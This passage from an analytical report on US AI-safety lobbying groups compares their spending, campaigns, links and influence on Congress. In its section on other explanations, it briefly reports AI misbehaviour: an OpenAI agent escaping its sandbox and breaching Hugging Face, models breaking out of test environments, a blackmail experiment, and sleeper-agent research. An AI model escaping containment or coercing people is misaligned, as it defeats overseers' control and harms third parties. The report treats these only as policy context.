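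The Alliance has spent six figures on advertising and criticised Meta and OpenAI for failing to protect children. In March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts job cuts in which someone has cited AI as a factor. The count passed 127,000 by April. It gives journalists a figure to cite, but it isn't a reliable measure of jobs lost to AI, since an employer who over-hired may prefer to blame technology.

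The Alliance's policy proposals are less specific than CAIP's were. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities* calls for baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release, and for bipartisan solutions. AIPN could endorse all of that, but the two groups introduce the subject differently. Beall starts with China and superintelligence, while the Alliance often starts with a lost job or a child talking to a chatbot.

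### The four groups compared

The spending figures cover different periods. Legis1's count for CAIP ends in March 2025, and AIPN registered in April. The table therefore gives quarterly averages to allow a rough comparison of scale.

| | AIPN | CAIP | ARI | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(4), with a sister charity | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) |
| Main audience | Members of Congress | Congressional staff | Congress, state lawmakers, voters | Public and press, with strong links to conservatives |
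| Risks stressed | Loss of control, China | Bioweapons, intelligence explosion, disempowerment | Current harms, with some security risks | Lost jobs, harm to children, unsafe advanced AI |
| Main demands | Government testing, export controls | Mandatory audits, liability, emergency powers | Protection of state AI laws, federal safeguards | Testing standards, no ban on state laws |
| Reported lobbying per quarter | About $132,000 (April–September 2025) | About $90,000 (December 2023–March 2025) | $260,000–$400,000 (April 2024–December 2025) | Not known |
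| Status in December 2026 | Open; filed a lobbying report in July | Closed since June 2025 | Open; filed a lobbying report in July | Open; signed a joint letter in mid-2026 |

### People in common

Larsen, who worked for both, is the clearest link between AIPN and CAIP. While at AIPN, he was also a researcher at the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. CAIP promoted the forecast when it came out in April 2025. CAIP's last newsletter also announced a podcast interview with Peter Wildeford, now AIPN's head of policy. These connections made it easy for CAIP's ideas to reach AIPN, but there is no sign that the two groups ever ran a campaign together.

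In 2024, before either held his present job, Beall and Steinhauser co-founded Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). It aimed to make AI safety an issue in that year's elections and get a safety law through Congress by December, but Congress passed no such law. Because the two men know and presumably trust each other, informal coordination between AIPN and the Alliance is likely, though their past partnership doesn't prove it.

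A more current link runs between AIPN and ARI. Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who lobbies for AIPN, joined Carson in announcing Public First, a political organisation with two super PACs for candidates who favour AI safeguards. The announcement, carried by the Institute for Family Studies, presented the venture as a response to the technology industry's $100 million campaign against regulation. Gage's *The AI Factions* lists both men as leaders of Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million. This is real cooperation, but Stewart works for a lobbying firm that AIPN hired, and his work with Carson does not commit AIPN to anything.

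### The fight over state laws

Preemption would be the natural subject for a joint campaign. Congress has considered it three times since 2025, and ARI and the Alliance opposed it each time.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The Alliance opposed it soon after launching, and ARI lobbied on the bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Gage credits an unusual coalition that put Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the same side as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley. Six days before the vote, Beall had told the House committee on China that preemption should ideally come with federal safety rules. His position was softer than the Alliance's and ARI's, though he was not defending the moratorium, which offered no safety rules in exchange.

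Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. ARI publicised a letter of protest from more than 290 state lawmakers, as MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, and Congress left preemption out of the bill. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Alliance opposed the order as well.

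The third attempt is harder for safety groups to judge. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, unlike the moratorium, it would impose transparency duties on the largest developers and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write rules on audits.

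ARI and the Alliance both opposed the draft but ran separate campaigns. In Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, ARI collected thousands of petitions from voters with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. It also promoted a new letter by lawmakers from 42 states. The Alliance signed a joint letter with more than 100 organisations, which Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces. ARI did not sign that letter, although several of its petition partners did and a footnote cites ARI's work. AIPN is not listed on the joint letter or among ARI's named partners, and its lobbying report for that quarter does not name the draft.

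The signatories mainly argue that companies could challenge almost any state rule about how AI behaves by claiming that it regulates development. The draft's supporters say states could still regulate deployment, but a company would stop its chatbot from explaining how to build a bioweapon mainly by training it to refuse, and training is development. Faced with such a challenge, a state attorney general with a small budget might give up before going to court.

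The legal scholar Charlie Bullock takes a position between the two camps. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption makes it harmful on balance unless Congress fixes it.

AIPN has more reason than ARI to consider such a bargain. ARI wants to keep state laws on children, workers and discrimination, and a federal framework for frontier models would not replace them. AIPN cares mostly about frontier models, and only Congress can set national rules for them. But the signatories also point out that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. If they are right, a group worried about loss of control would give up the states' power to act for little more than disclosure and audits.

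The groups may also disagree about open models, whose weights are published. In March 2025 CAIP published an opinion piece titled *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. Three months later Beall proposed his capability limit on publishing weights. The two positions would be compatible if the limit were high enough to allow today's open models, but Beall did not say where he would set it.

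## How much influence AIPN has, and what critics say

A lobbying group can have influence by gaining access to lawmakers, changing what they say in public, changing which bills move forward, or changing the law. Success at one of these need not lead to the others. Shortly before it closed, the Center for AI Policy had held 406 meetings on Capitol Hill, but Congress had passed none of the eight bills in its last newsletter. There is good evidence that AIPN has gained access, and it can plausibly claim to have affected what some members say, but its effect on bills and laws is much harder to show.

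### Access to lawmakers

Starr's two dozen private events are hard to check because he named no guests. The public record is better evidence of AIPN's influence. A House committee chose Beall as one of three witnesses for its June 2025 hearing on AI and China, and AIPN's seven registered lobbyists include two former members of the House.

AIPN gained this access with very little money. By Bloomberg Law's figures, AI-related lobbying brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, which implies about $39 million a year earlier. AIPN reported spending about $132,000 a quarter in mid-2025, roughly one dollar for every 400 in the 2026 figure. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's chip bill the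 year before. If Banks was right, Nvidia spent more than four times AIPN's whole 2025 budget on that one bill.

### What lawmakers say

AIPN's sister charity, AIPI, makes the boldest claim of influence. In its 2026 appeal on Manifund, AIPI wrote that hardly anyone on Capitol Hill was talking about its subjects at the start of 2025. It said over 30 members of Congress from both parties had since discussed AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in public without disparaging or dismissing the topic, and it claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift".

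The claim is more modest than it sounds. If "substantial" and "sizable" each mean about half, AIPI is claiming credit for a quarter of the change, or about eight of the 535 members of Congress. That would still be a good result for such a small team. But the appeal gives no names or dates, and its standard is low, since a member could meet it by asking one serious question at a hearing. ControlAI also briefs members and staff, and could claim credit for some of the same members.

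The starting point of the shift AIPI describes is also doubtful. In 2023, two years before AIPN registered to lobby, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI. A year later, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Lieu was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. The article linked such changes of heart to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta. By 2025 Lieu was reposting Beall's message about superintelligence. Some of the shift may therefore be a return to earlier worries, and industry lobbying could reverse it again.

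AIPI's main example is the June 2025 hearing. In its appeal, AIPI quotes the newsletter *Transformer*, which described "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". Peter Wildeford went further and called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Wildeford didn't yet work for AIPN and AIPI, where he later became head of policy, but he wasn't neutral, because the institute he co-founded had helped produce the chip-smuggling estimate that Beall cited.

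Mowshowitz was less impressed. He wrote that most of the hearing was rhetoric about beating China, and that the discussion only sometimes reached the dangers of superintelligence. He thought some of the questions were excellent and called the hearing "a start", but the conversation was still far from where he wanted it to be in 2025. All three reviewers wanted Congress to take superintelligence seriously, so their reviews don't show how the hearing looked to a sceptic.

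The order of events also limits the credit Beall can take for the hearing. Before any witness spoke, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act. Representative Neal Dunn asked about Anthropic's blackmail experiment and a paper on "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally for months before they turn harmful. Beall's testimony can't have prompted questions that members brought with them, though AIPN's private briefings or the news might have.

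Beall did give plain answers. When a member asked whether outside testing should be compulsory, Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that it was too early to say. Beall, asked about jobs, warned that people might become unemployable. He ended the hearing by saying that the industry's talk of universal basic income reminded him of the road to the gulag. Mowshowitz would not have put it that way but was glad someone had raised the problem.

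### What happened to the bills

The clearest change in federal law came in the annual defence act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon and requires it to study how AGI might develop, how close rivals are to it and what risks it poses. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The committee's members include the deputy heads of the armed services. Its task, according to DefenseScoop (2025), is to make policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of systems more advanced than any that exist.

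This is close to what Beall means by "prepare", though it falls short of the test programme he requested. But another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, states in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped shape both the House and Senate versions of the section. Neither AIPN's 2025 appeal nor AIPI's 2026 appeal contains a comparable claim about any law. But AIPN's appeal came out before the act passed, so the lack of a claim about this one proves little.

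The same act required the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site. This requirement resembles the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which was still on AIPN's list of bills six months later, presumably because AIPN thought the new law left some of the work undone.

AIPN's best prospect now is the next defence bill. In July 2026, Senate negotiators added three chip measures from AIPN's list to a package of amendments: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last the three measures needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not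 passed the bill.

If the NDAA passes with the chip measures, AIPN will be one of many claiming credit. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* noted in July that ARI had endorsed all three. Banks championed the Overwatch Act, and Elizabeth Warren backed all three measures. A scandal at Nvidia also helped the company's opponents. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the push for new controls to Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing, on the day of Scott's endorsement, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The scandal may explain why Scott changed his mind, but it broke in November, so it can't explain why the bills were in the Senate package in July.

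Bills aimed directly at the dangers of advanced AI have done worse. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One was Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The other was probably John Kennedy's proposal for an AI "kill switch" (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). The blocks don't show that a majority opposed either bill. They are also a poor test of AIPN's own lobbying, because its *Lobbying Report* for April to June named neither bill.

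The AI Risk Evaluation Act is a better measure of AIPN's influence, because AIPN did lobby on it and it comes closest to Beall's test programme. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Act's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, spent part of September pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill. That bill was very probably this one, and there is no sign that they got the vote.

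A third effort involved Cruz himself, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. According to sources cited on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), the senators' bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the text and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

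The measures on AIPN's list that have advanced furthest are the ones about China. A senator can vote to keep chips from a rival without having thought about superintelligence, so the progress of these bills is little evidence that AIPN has persuaded anyone of its distinctive argument, that people could lose control of AI.

### Other explanations

Timing can rule out some explanations, since a cause has to come before its effect.

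| Possible cause | When | What it could help explain | What came too early for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPN's private events and lobbying | Events from about 2024; registered April 2025 | The 2025 hearing and everything after it | Lieu's alarm in 2023 |
| Better models and published safety tests | Throughout | All of it | Nothing |
| An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face | July 2026 | The September bills; the November caucus | The 2025 hearing; the 2025 defence act |
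| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | Momentum for the Cruz–Klobuchar bill | The chip measures' progress in July |
| The midterm elections | November 2026, after months of campaigning | The November caucus | The 2025 hearing; the 2025 defence act |

The most serious alternative explanation to lobbying is that AI models improved, which fits the timing of every event. Dunn's questions in 2025 were based on tests of AI systems, and by April 2026 members of Congress were meeting to discuss Mythos.

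In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Gold wrote that Coxon's warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. AIPN had spent more than a year trying to alert lawmakers over dinner, and Coxon's resignation may have reached more of them in a week. But the warnings didn't lead to a law, and the Cruz–Klobuchar talks stalled that same month.

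The explanations can also be combined. A breach can make members want to act before they know what to do, and a lobbyist who has already explained loss of control and has a bill ready may then matter a good deal. This is Wildeford's idea of preparing for "policy windows". It would be the best argument for AIPN's influence if someone could show that a member used AIPN's text after an incident, but nobody has yet done so in public.

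### The hard case: a new caucus

On 19 November 2026, 26 members of the House announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will promote bipartisan bills and arrange expert briefings after AI security incidents. Seven of the founders are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called notable given the White House's firm opposition to regulating AI. The co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran.

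The caucus looks like what AIPN has been working for. It has members from both parties, and its press release lists "loss of control over advanced systems" as a danger, alongside misuse and threats to national security. But the reasons Whitesides gave were the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's warning that its own models had also broken out of test environments. He also cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. Smalley's account does not mention AIPN, but this is only weak evidence against the group's influence, because politicians seldom thank lobbyists in press releases.

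Moran is the most interesting of the founders because he was at the 2025 hearing. He said there that AI systems in effect write their own rules and would soon do their own research. He then asked the question about a red line, which Beall answered.

This shows that Moran took the subject seriously 17 months before the caucus began, so neither the breach nor the midterms can have created his interest. He had also heard AIPN's argument from Beall at least once, but that doesn't show that Beall persuaded him, because Moran raised automated research before Beall answered. He might have learned about it from an AIPN briefing, another group or his own staff. None of this is evidence about the other 25 founders.

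AIPN could make its case much stronger by publishing, with the founders' permission, which of them it had briefed and when. If most of the seven Republicans had come to its dinners before July 2026, and few of the Republicans who stayed out had, that would be good evidence for its case. Even then, the difference may be because AIPN invites people who are already interested.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

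Critics have mostly attacked the AI safety movement as a whole. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, called it the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics say a few very rich donors, many of them connected with effective altruism, pay for a network of organisations that frighten the public and politicians into accepting regulation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has mapped the network's funders, with Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn prominent among them. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, has also published a critical report. Critics also accuse groups that court conservatives of astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous popular movement.

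None of these critics seems to have singled out AIPN, and some of the best-known criticism was published before it began lobbying. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was about Open Philanthropy, which was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The complaint about rich donors fits AIPI fairly well, since about 70% of its reported income came from the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund. AIPN is harder to judge because it does not have to publish its donors' names. Starr wrote that all its money came from individual donors, but these could be a few very rich people rather than a broad base of supporters. AIPN could answer the complaint by naming its largest donors.

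The word "complex" also suggests coordination that the record doesn't support. When the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, eight funders, including Open Philanthropy, refused to save it. A coordinated network would probably have kept its bluntest lobbyists or shut them down in a more orderly way.

Politico also alleged that the network's priorities could benefit leading AI companies with ties to it. AIPN has an indirect tie to Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, where Chris Stewart has a role. Both AIPN and Anthropic want tighter export controls and more government testing. But according to Starr, AIPN received no company donations in the year he described, though his account doesn't rule out gifts from company employees. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would also bar Anthropic and its competitors from releasing advanced systems that had not gone through the government's programme.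 If AIPN supports that bill, as seems likely, its support is hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic.

The charge of astroturfing fits AIPN least, because the group lobbies under its own name through registered lobbyists and doesn't claim a mass membership. It is more open to criticism over AIPI's polling, because the pollsters and the lobbyists overlap. Readers can check the polls by reading the questions and comparing the answers with other pollsters' results.

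The criticism closest to AIPN concerns Beall. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* examined the super PAC Beall had launched around the time of the Gladstone report. One of the Harris brothers replied that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had played no part in the timing, and that Beall ran the committee independently. Beall made that separation less clear by praising the report and adding, "now, the real work begins". His comment shows that Beall, who co-wrote the report, was moving from analysis to campaigning almost at once. That doesn't make the report wrong, but readers were entitled to know it.

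Funding has also drawn suspicion in Congress. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Ashley Hinson asked Clark how Anthropic handled conflicts of interest, given its staff's links with Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company wanted to win the race and build reliable technology. Mowshowitz objected that Hinson treated a wish to survive as a conflict of interest but overlooked lobbying by large technology companies.

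The critics have interests of their own. Sacks's venture firm has invested in AI companies, and Weiss-Blatt has built a newsletter around the claim that fear of AI is overblown. The industry campaign that helped change Lieu's tone included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, so both sides have rich donors. Starr told AIPN's donors that without groups like it, corporate lobbyists would be unopposed in more of these debates. Given the sums involved, that is a fair reply to the complaint about money, but not to the complaint about secrecy.

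### Does catastrophe crowd out current harms?

Other critics think AIPN's cause gets too much attention. Unlike Sacks, they want more regulation of AI, aimed at the damage it already does. Politico warned in its article that the focus on an AI apocalypse was "potentially boxing out other worries". Members of Congress have limited time, and time spent on superintelligence leaves less for fraud or biased hiring software.

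AIPN is open to this criticism because it tells donors that it concentrates on AGI instead of current harms. But legislators have so far found it easier to act on current harms than on catastrophe, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of catastrophe were crowding out other worries. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate deepfakes, while the Senate's AI safety bills stalled. Lau and colleagues recorded that in September 2026 California's governor signed 13 bills on children's safety online and a law that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone.

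The complaint may still be right about donors' money and skilled staff's time, which can't be judged from laws. But some measures serve both causes. AIPN's list includes bills on whistleblower protection and AI incident reporting, and an engineer who reports a dangerous chatbot would need the same protection as one who reports a system that has escaped its makers' control.
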